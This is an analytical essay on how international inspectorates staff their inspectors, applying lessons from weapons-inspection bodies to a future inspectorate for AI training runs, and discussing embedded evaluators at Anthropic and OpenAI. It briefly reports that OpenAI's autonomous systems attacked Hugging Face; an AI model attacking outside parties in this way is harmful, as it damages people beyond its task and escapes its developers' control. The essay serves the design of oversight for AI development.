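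The slow hiring has more to do with contract type. Applicants for the contract posts must register in an EU recruitment database and separately tell the AI Office they are interested. When a post opens, the Office searches its list for the best matches, who may then have to sit multiple-choice tests and attend an interview. The Commission does not have to offer a job to anyone who completes these steps. For the 2027 posts, the deadline was 8 September 2026, so some applicants could wait more than a year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

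The AI Office's first contracts last one year, with a possible extension, compared with two years at the OPCW and three at the IAEA. This might also deter an engineer with a secure job from moving to Brussels, but none of the people whom Transformer quoted on the Office's troubles complained about contract length. They blamed pay, bureaucracy, the small number of European specialists and the fact that many of these specialists would rather live in London or Paris.

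Nationality restricts recruitment under either type of contract. The 2026 call accepts only EU citizens, and national experts must normally come from the EU or a few closely associated countries. The Commission says it can employ other nationals under certain conditions. But in 2023 the American economist Fiona Scott Morton gave up her appointment as its chief competition economist after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. An American appointed to the AI Office, which supervises American companies, would probably meet similar opposition.

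Borrowing more national experts would avoid the pay scales, because the home employer pays their salaries. But most people with recent experience of training large models work for companies, and the Commission seldom lets companies lend staff. National administrations could lend AI specialists, but they have too few themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Brussels and the member states are building up their oversight at the same time and competing for the same people. A loan from a national regulator would therefore mostly move the shortage from one office to another.

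The Office can still draw on outsiders without employing them. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps it supervise AI models, much as a roster would. Panel members can advise on difficult questions, but they are unlikely to replace staff who follow a company's models from month to month.

Even with the forty more people planned, the two enforcement units would have only about 111. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models had proposed 200 people for the whole team implementing the AI Act, half of them in the safety unit.

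If the 27 technology specialists who joined in 2024 have the same kind of contract as the 2027 recruits, the six-year limit will force any who are still there to leave around 2030, much as the OPCW lost a large group of inspectors at once in 2023. According to the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026), another AI Office notice, the six-year maximum on fixed-term contracts counts time in any EU institution, so they could not move to a similar contract at another one. The EU's separate agencies can sometimes offer permanent contracts, so the AI Office might have been able to keep its specialists longer if the EU had set it up as an agency instead of a part of the Commission.

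## What the cases share and where they differ

Staffing caused problems in all six cases. Organisations that borrowed people faced doubts about influence and fairness, while those that hired their own lost experienced staff on a fixed timetable or struggled to fill posts. The evidence for these problems is uneven. In the table, N marks entries based on numbers, D those based on documents such as rules and official inquiries, and O those based on the opinions of participants or observers. Iraq has two rows because the UN changed its staffing model there.

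| | Loyalty | Impartiality | Skills currency | Knowledge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM (lent staff) | Its head accepted that information might reach governments (O) | Many saw it as under American influence (O) | Weapons specialists from national laboratories, less experienced in later years (O) | Inspectors often unavailable for return visits (O) |
| UNMOVIC (UN-paid staff) | UN contracts, intelligence in one direction only (D) | Roster from more than 50 countries (N) | Several weeks' training for everyone (D) | Kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff (N) |
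| UN Secretariat (lent staff) | Staff unions expected loyalty to the payer (O) | About 80% from developed countries (N) | Only about 36 of 106 peacekeeping posts needed serving officers (N) | One tribunal needed 17 exemptions to keep lent staff (N) |
| OPCW (hired staff) | Inquiry found that two former inspectors broke confidentiality (D) | Outside laboratories can check each other's results (D) | Applicants need five to seven years' experience (D) | 35 inspectors reached the limit in 2023 (N) |
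| CTBTO (hired staff and roster) | Governments can withdraw their nominees (D) | No inspectors from the requesting or inspected state (D) | About half the roster had no practical training in 2025 (N) | 12 years between large exercises, seven-year limit for staff (N) |
| IAEA (hired inspectors) | Regular budget pays all inspectors (D) | Iran rejected about a third of its core inspectors (N) | Governments provide training at enrichment plants (D) | 360 of 1,136 professionals due to leave within seven years (N) |
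| European Commission (lent experts) | Experts felt closer to the Commission than to their own country (N, O) | Experts from countries that favour national powers more often saw themselves as representatives (N, O) | Mostly from public administrations (D) | Loans normally end within four years (D) |

The evidence is weakest on loyalty, which is probably what governments worry about most. The only numbers in that column come from the Commission survey, and they are based on officials' reports about themselves. Most of the other entries are rules for how inspectors should behave. Nobody seems to have proved, in any of the six cases, that an inspector falsified a finding on a government's orders, perhaps because this rarely happens or because those who do it hide it well.

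Knowledge loss is easier to measure, but some of the figures are not very informative. The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) gives its inspectorate a score of 100 per cent for putting a knowledge-retention framework in place in 2023, when 21 team leaders reached the seven-year limit. That score does not measure how much knowledge was lost when they left. A more useful figure in the same document is that only 82 per cent of the relevant inspectors were fully certified for special missions in 2023, against a target of 100 per cent, which the OPCW met in 2024. The departures may explain the shortfall, although the pandemic had also disrupted training.

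The documents mostly describe what people knew when they arrived, not whether they kept their skills current. An OPCW vacancy notice, for example, requires inspectors to have at least five years' relevant experience with a postgraduate degree, or seven with a first degree. Meeting that requirement is little indication of how well the same person understands current practice six years later.

The organisations share a ban on taking instructions from governments, but all of them still depend on governments for something besides money, such as training, laboratories, satellite images or the experts themselves.

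### What length of service does

Some effects of length of service follow from arithmetic, whoever employs the inspectors. If an inspectorate has N people who each serve exactly T years, and their starting dates are spread evenly, N/T people leave every year.

An inspectorate of 140 people would lose 20 a year with seven-year terms and 70 a year with two-year terms. For comparison, the OPCW's inspections programme had 121 professional posts in 2024.

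If training takes six months, as at the IAEA, an inspector is productive for 93 per cent of a seven-year term and 75 per cent of a two-year term. At any time, an inspectorate of 140 people would have ten in training and 130 at work if terms lasted seven years, and 35 in training and 105 at work if they lasted two. With two-year terms, it would have to employ about 173 people to have 130 at work.

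The difference in experience is larger. Starting dates are evenly spread, so lengths of service are too, from zero to the full term of T years. For terms of at least three years, the share of staff with more than three years' experience is therefore (T − 3)/T, which is 57 per cent for a seven-year term. The share is zero for a two-year term.

| Term in years | Departures a year | Productive share of term | Staff with over three years' experience | Average years since outside practice |
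|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 75% | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 35 | 88% | 25% | 2 |
| 7 | 20 | 93% | 57% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 95% | 70% | 5 |
| 20 | 7 | 98% | 85% | 10 |

The last column shows the drawback of long service. If inspectors come straight from a laboratory or factory, their average time away from it and their average experience as an inspector are both half the term, which is 3.5 years for the seven-year staff and one year for the two-year staff. The 57 per cent who have inspected for more than three years have also been away from outside practice for that long. Changing the length of the term therefore cannot both increase inspectors' experience and reduce their time away from outside practice.

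How much this matters depends on the field. A specialist in 1940s shells loses little by spending five years away from a laboratory, but a software developer may lose a lot.

The table also shows that training time is a good argument against two-year terms but a weak one against the seven-year limit. Extending a term from two years to seven raises the productive share by 18 percentage points, while extending it from seven to 20 adds only about five more. The better argument for terms longer than seven years is that inspectors gain experience slowly. The OPCW's 3,530 inspector days in 2024 come to about 29 for each professional post in the inspections programme. At that rate, someone on a two-year term would spend only about 44 days on inspections after finishing training.

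An inspectorate can partly avoid the trade-off by rehiring former inspectors, as the OPCW has been freer to do since March 2025. Suppose 20 of the 140 inspectors were on a second seven-year term and had worked in their field during the break. They would average 10.5 years of inspecting experience, raising the inspectorate's average from 3.5 years to 4.5. The average time since outside practice would stay at 3.5 years. People on a roster keep their outside skills fresher still, but they get less practice at inspecting.

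Early departures raise turnover above what the formula predicts, and exceptions that let people stay longer lower it. Dividing the number of staff by annual departures gives an estimate of how long people actually stay. The IAEA lost 249 regular professionals in the two years to June 2025, or about 125 a year from a staff of 1,136, which implies an average stay of about nine years. A strict seven-year term would have meant about 162 departures a year. The estimate is rough because it covers the whole agency during a budget squeeze, but it fits what OPCW member states noted in 2023, that comparable non-career organisations applied their limits more flexibly.

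### Why people who arrive together leave together

The formula gives a steady flow of departures only if starting dates are spread out. If a new inspectorate hires all 140 people on the same day on seven-year terms, they will all have to leave together seven years later. Their replacements, hired together on the same terms, will all leave seven years after that. Turnover still averages 20 a year, but right after each changeover the inspectorate has 140 beginners and no experienced colleagues to teach them.

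A new organisation can easily have this problem because it needs a full staff quickly. Hiring 20 people a year would avoid it, but the inspectorate would take seven years to reach full strength. A better solution is to hire everyone at the start and give them first terms of different lengths. Seven groups of 20 could serve four, five, six, seven, eight, nine and ten years, which keeps the average at seven. Twenty people would then leave each year from year four onwards, because the last of the original staff leave in year ten and the first replacements, hired in year four, reach their seven-year limit in year eleven.

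The organisation would also have to spread departures within each speciality. If its only five experts on an instrument all have four-year terms, it will lose that skill all at once, even if total turnover is steady. It would also need a fair way to decide who gets ten years and who gets four.

The OPCW's early exceptions to its seven-year limit helped spread out the departures of its first staff. Under its 2003 decision, no more than a tenth of the number of staff in post in July 1999 could remain by January 2009, and nobody with more than seven years' service could remain by the end of that year. In 2011 the OPCW adopted the final version of the exception, which allowed extensions up to ten years' total service, but only for work on verifying the destruction of chemical weapons. All staff with more than seven years' service had to leave by 29 April 2016.

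Inspectors who replaced them that spring would have reached their own limit in 2023. That year 35 inspectors reached the limit, about twice the 17 a year expected from 121 posts. The link between the two dates is only a plausible inference. If it is correct, the OPCW recreated the problem by ending all the extensions on the same day, and could have avoided this by giving each one its own end date.

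### Four choices that usually come together

Arguments about secondment often treat four separate choices as one: who pays the inspectors, who selects them, how long they stay, and whether they return to the government that sent them. Governments typically nominated and paid UNSCOM's inspectors, who stayed briefly and had jobs waiting at home. But the UN paid Yakimetz while he was on secondment from the Soviet government, and UNMOVIC paid roster members who presumably went back to other employers. The United States usually pays its cost-free experts through the IAEA, which appoints them itself.

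Who pays the staff has its clearest effect on which countries take part. Poorer countries lent the UN few people, but UNMOVIC could recruit from them because it paid its inspectors itself. At the IAEA, sponsors also influence which projects go ahead. Pay probably affects loyalty too, as the UN's staff unions argued, but none of the cases measures this effect separately.

Selection affects whether inspectors are competent and whether other states will accept them. The UN Secretariat could have checked the qualifications of government nominees without paying their salaries. The inspected state can also reject inspectors regardless of who pays them, as Iran did with the IAEA's own employees. Selection affects the mix of nationalities even when the organisation pays everyone, as in the OPCW rehiring dispute that Gordon and Ward Neiman described.

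How long staff stay is the main influence on how much knowledge a body loses and how current its skills are. UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors and the OPCW hires its own, but both lost people who knew the work. The lawyers lent to the Yugoslavia tribunal stayed long enough to become hard to replace. In July 2025 the OPCW reported that its seven-year limit on service was making it harder not only to train inspectors but also to help member states build their own expertise.

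Whether staff return to the government that sent them affects their incentives during the loan and where their knowledge goes afterwards. The Commission survey helps to separate the effect of returning from the effect of who pays, because home employers paid all the officials it covered. Trondal and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that officials who expected to return were less independent, and firmer support for the effect of equal treatment. The survey went to all 1,098 national experts then at the Commission, but only about 400 replied, and those with divided loyalties may have been less willing to answer.

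Even a loyal inspector takes knowledge home, which can be useful at the IAEA but was dangerous in Iraq. An employment contract can restrict what former inspectors pass on, but the restriction is hard to enforce once they are back among their old colleagues.

The cases do not show how much an inspector's loyalty depends on who pays them and how much on having a job waiting at home, because the two usually go together. The change from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC does little to separate the two, because so much else changed at the same time. The Commission survey allows a comparison between officials who expect to return and those who do not, but they are all paid by the same kind of body.

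The IAEA's cost-free experts might provide a better test. Researchers could compare those paid directly by their governments with those paid through the IAEA, choosing people from the same country who do similar work and expect to go home afterwards. This would show whether it matters who issues the payslip, although a government would still fund both groups. But the IAEA has only a few dozen such experts, and researchers would need a better measure of loyalty than the experts' own answers.

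A verification body can make these choices separately without waiting for such a study. It could pay lent experts from its own budget, select them in an open competition and keep them for five years. Poorer countries could then take part, and at any time two fifths of the experts would have served for more than three years. The main remaining worry would be that the governments expecting them back could influence them.

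## Staffing inspectors of AI training runs and data centres

No international body inspects AI training runs or data centres, and no treaty provides for one. Researchers have written in detail about what such inspectors would check, but much less about who would employ them. The nearest working examples are the outside assessors whom two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let into their offices in the autumn of 2026.

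### What the inspectors would do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would rule out new models that use as much training computation as some existing ones.

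Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the coalition would track them. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have "ongoing physical access" to the chips, then visit less often once engineers had developed tamper-resistant on-chip controls. The plan also includes challenge inspections and interviews with researchers.

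*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a wider range of rules, including one that would require companies to test a powerful model for dangers before releasing it widely. It describes six ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three, which are technical, still need a lot of research, but interviews and whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon. An inspectorate set up in the next few years would therefore depend more on people than one set up later.

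These proposals imply roughly four jobs:

- **Counting chips:** comparing the chips in a data centre with what the owner declared.
- **Looking after equipment:** installing and checking the sensors, network taps, seals and cameras that watch the chips between visits.
- **Examining records of training runs:** checking that a company trained a model in the way it claims, for example by rerunning part of the work and comparing the results.
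- **Assessing models:** testing what a model can do and whether it behaves safely.

Checking compliance with a limit on the size of training runs mainly requires the first three. Checking compliance with a rule about test results also requires the fourth, which takes the scarcest skills.

Neither proposal's outline specifies who would employ these people. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body coordinate verification under an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China. Their agreement would also support the two countries' own efforts to check on each other, so the inspectors could be international employees, American and Chinese government staff, or both. Baker and colleagues, in their summary, name no employer for the people who would fit the sensors or hold the interviews, which is understandable because they are still working out whether verification is technically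 possible. But both sides would have to vet the network taps, and they would presumably care just as much about who installs them.

### What is different about AI

Knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than knowledge of chemical plants or centrifuges. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined measure of benchmark scores. That is roughly two years of past progress in one, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. An engineer who left a company like Anthropic two years ago may no longer know how it trains its models. This affects some of the four jobs less than others, since a person who can count chips and recognise a broken seal will still be able to do so in ten years.

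Much of the knowledge is also concentrated in a few companies in two rival countries. If an AI agreement copied the test-ban treaty's nationality rule and the United States asked for an inspection in China, the team could include neither Americans nor Chinese, which would exclude most of the people who have trained a leading model. The inspectorate would have to accept experts from the two rivals or rely on people who had learned about such models without training one.

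Pay is a bigger obstacle than in any of the earlier cases. The OPCW offered mid-grade inspectors about $99,000 a year in 2023, and the EU's AI Office advertised salaries of at most $120,000 in 2025. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. But a new body could set its own pay scale. Giving 30 specialists an extra $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, which is 6 to 7 per cent of the CTBTO's budget. They would still earn less than half what the companies pay their best people, but some would accept that for work they thought important.

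An AI inspector could also carry away very valuable secrets. A weapons inspector who learns a factory's layout may help someone bomb it, but she cannot give them the factory's capacity to make weapons. An AI inspector who reads the records of a training run might learn a method that would save a rival months of work, and could remember it without copying any files. Both governments and companies would want that information.

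For this reason, loyalty to a company matters as well as loyalty to a state. An inspector who owns shares in an AI company loses money if her finding delays its next model. One who hopes to work there has a reason to avoid offending it. Beth Barnes, who heads METR and used to work at OpenAI, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest. When she left, she also signed an agreement not to disparage the company, though later legal advice suggested it was unlikely to be enforceable. Few oaths of office for international staff were written with such agreements in mind.

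The two kinds of loyalty can also reinforce each other. An inspector who used to work for an American AI company has both commercial and national reasons to find fault with a Chinese competitor and to be lenient with her old company.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

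Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. METR pays them. METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no money from leading AI companies or donations from their employees, but it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. Its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

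OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the assessors? | METR | Transluce |
| Does the company pay them? | No, but it gives free use of its models | No, but it covers computing costs |
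| How long? | 11 weeks for the first detailed report | Six weeks from early December |
| What access? | "Employee-like", with about 15 staff interviews | A few models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, for any non-public information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Can the company block publication? | No | Yes, for results on models it uses only internally |

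OpenAI must also approve each of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. This resembles designation under the test-ban treaty, except that OpenAI has agreed on the kinds of problem it will look for, whereas a state can reject an inspector without giving a reason.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them, which might well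 put off an employee with a complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the pilots were happening at all but thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

### Who decides what readers can see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It stated its main conclusions freely in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

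The terms of an earlier METR review gave Anthropic more control over publication. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but removed nothing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company no longer has a veto. It nevertheless removed far more from the November report, probably because those reviewers had seen internal data, so they had more to report and the company had more to remove. The earlier reviewers had seen only a written risk report.

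Readers who trust METR can accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence. China and the United States could hardly accept assurances about each other's companies on the same basis. An international inspectorate would face this problem in nearly every report, and its inspectors' reputation for impartiality would have to make up for the missing evidence.

OpenAI's arrangement partly remedies this. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access and redactions there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still belongs to the organisation under assessment. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less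 so for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

### Can such assessors be independent?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argued that METR had too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time.

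He wrote this before METR's November report, which prompted calls for new regulation. METR was evidently willing to publish something inconvenient for its host, but his point about revocable access still holds. A bank supervisor can stay even when the bank wants her to leave, because she has a legal right to be there. A treaty could give AI inspectors similar protection, although Iran's treatment of the IAEA shows that states do not always honour a legal duty to admit inspectors.

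Funding raises a related problem. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but it also pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Regular dues from member states would give an inspectorate such funding from the start, as they do for the IAEA's inspectors.

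The pilots also suggest how long inspectors need to stay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to keep six people at OpenAI for four months, covering training, testing and internal use. If Apollo is right, a team that visits for two weeks before a model's release will miss a lot. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even good access may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

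### Which staffing model suits which job

The four models from the earlier cases all have some use here, as does a fifth, in which inspectors openly work for one of the governments. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, let each side send its own inspectors to the other's territory for up to 18 inspections a year. Nobody expected these inspectors to be neutral, so hidden loyalties were not a concern. But the arrangement depended on relations between the two governments. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

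| | Direct hire | Secondment | State-funded expert | Roster | National inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Good | Acceptable | Unnecessary | For large one-off counts | Good |
| Looking after equipment | Best | Poor | For design | Poor | For joint checks only |
| Examining training records | Best | Poor | For developing methods | For disputed cases | Poor |
| Assessing models | Good, if the pay is high enough | Good for current skills | Good for current skills | For rare specialities | Poor |

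Counting chips requires honesty and patience more than advanced skills, and a second team can repeat the count. National inspectors would suit this work well, because each government would see the result for itself and learn little about how the other trains its models. The main risk is to the site's physical security. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to be able to disrupt forbidden development if necessary, so a government might reasonably fear that inspectors were also noting the location of the power supply. Inspectors should therefore report the number of chips they found but not the layout of the site.

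The inspectorate's own long-serving employees should run its equipment. Otherwise states might suspect it of hiding spying devices, as happened with UNSCOM's American-run equipment. American and Chinese experts could examine each type of sensor together before it is installed, and take random samples apart afterwards. But if either government's technicians maintained the sensors alone, the other government would have good reason to doubt the readings. Long service also helps, because someone who has maintained a site's sensors for ten years will know which faults are normal.

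Training records are more sensitive. A company is very unlikely to show them to an employee of a rival government, and would be almost as reluctant to show them to a seconded official who will soon return to her ministry. Directly hired staff on fairly long terms are the safest choice. If a result is disputed, two teams that have no contact with each other could rerun the same part of the training, much as the OPCW sends samples to two laboratories. State-funded experts could help develop the method without seeing a real company's records.

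Borrowing staff is most attractive for assessing models, because the skills go out of date so quickly. Governments' AI institutes, universities and nonprofits such as METR could lend people who were testing the latest models only weeks before. The inspectorate should pay their salaries itself, so that poorer countries can take part. A roster would help with specialists whom the inspectorate needs for only a few days a year, such as virologists who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. But people on a roster could not follow a training run for months unless their employers were unusually willing to release them.

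The inspectorate should not take staff on secondment from AI companies. These secondees would have the most current skills, but they would be inspecting their own employer or its competitors.

### An example with 100 posts

Suppose an inspectorate had 100 professional posts. Thirty would be long-term posts, held for an average of 15 years, for staff who look after equipment, keep the chip accounts and lead inspections. Fifty would be seven-year posts for site inspectors, examiners of training records and some model assessors. The other 20 would be two-year posts for seconded model assessors.

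With evenly spread starting dates, the turnover formula N/T gives these figures:

| | Posts | Years of service | Leave each year | With over three years' experience | With over seven years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 30 | 15 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| Seven-year | 50 | 7 | 7 | 29 | 0 |
| Lent | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **The mix** | **100** | | **19** | **53** | **16** |
| All seven-year | 100 | 7 | 14 | 57 | 0 |
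| All two-year | 100 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

About 19 people would leave each year, more than half of them seconded staff, who make up a fifth of the total. If everyone trained for six months, about ten people would be in training at any time, compared with seven if every post lasted seven years and 25 if every post lasted two years.

The mix looks slightly worse on average than giving everyone seven years. It would lose five more people a year and have four fewer with over three years' experience. Its staff would also have been away from outside practice for longer, 4.2 years on average instead of 3.5, because the long-term employees raise the average. But it would have 16 people who had inspected for over seven years, compared with none under a uniform seven-year limit, and 38 who had come from outside work within the last two years, compared with 29. This is worth the extra turnover only if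 the jobs differ as much as they seem to. A body that only counted chips would do better with long terms for nearly everybody.

Turnover depends strongly on the length of the loans. If the lent experts stayed for four years, only five would leave each year, and total turnover would be about 14 a year, the same as with uniform seven-year terms. But their skills would be four years old by the end. Two years seems a reasonable starting point while the field is moving this fast, with extensions for people in the middle of a case.

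A hundred posts would cover only a small number of companies and data centres. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, so 20 assessors could keep teams of that size at eight companies. Continuous physical access to chips takes more staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four employees, or about five allowing for holidays and training. If all 50 of the seven-year staff did nothing else, they could keep one person on duty at each of ten data centres. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would probably need several times as many inspectors, at least until sensors could replace some of them.

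### Rules for the people

The inspectorate should vet candidates itself. The United States and China would not trust each other's security clearances, so national checks could only be part of the evidence. States would insist on a right to refuse named inspectors, but they should have to give a reason, as OpenAI in effect does, and the number they can refuse each year should be limited. Otherwise a state could remove the inspectors who understand its programme best, as Iran did in 2023. The inspectorate in the example had only 16 people with more than seven years' experience, so it could not withstand many such refusals.

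Staff and their spouses should not own shares in AI developers, chipmakers or data centre operators. Broad investment funds could be an exception, since it is hard to save for a pension without indirectly owning some of these shares. Candidates who hold shares they cannot yet sell should wait to join, or at least not work on that company's cases. These rules would exclude some good engineers, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, but they are needed because an inspector's finding could be worth billions to a company.

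Cooling-off periods should apply both when an inspector joins and when she leaves. She should not inspect her former employer for her first two or three years. For a year after leaving, she should not work for any company she has inspected, and the inspectorate should pay her salary during that year. About nine people would leave the directly hired posts each year, so at the OPCW's rates of pay these salaries would cost roughly $900,000 a year. A longer ban would protect companies better, but even a year away from the field is a serious setback for an AI engineer, and three years might persuade the best candidates not to apply.

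Rules on access can reduce the harm any one person could do. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames, so that only the researchers involved know which company they are dealing with. An international inspectorate could do the same, and could also require inspectors to work in pairs of different nationalities and to leave their notes in a sealed room at the site. Inspectors should use the inspectorate's own computers, because they have to assume that a company can read anything they write on its laptops. If a company wants something removed from a report, a panel that excludes both the company's staff and its government should decide.

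The inspectorate would also be a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and has spent more on security since. A body that held the secrets of every leading AI company would attract much more capable attackers, including some working for its own member states.

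The best objection to the mix is that the 20 seconded experts would stay for the shortest time, see some of the most valuable secrets and then return to institutions with a strong interest in learning them. A cooling-off period cannot help, because secondees are meant to go back to their employers. The inspectorate could keep them away from real models and have them design tests for permanent staff to run. But this would waste much of the skill they were borrowed for, because good assessors change their tests as they see how a model responds.

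The alternative is to hire those 20 people directly for seven years and pay them far more. An extra $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, and total turnover would fall to 12. Many would then leave for AI companies instead of governments, so some secrets would still leak, but the inspectorate could choose whom it hired and impose a cooling-off period. Direct hiring is probably better for work inside the leading American and Chinese companies, if member states will pay for it. Seconded experts could still develop tests and sensors, where they would see few secrets.
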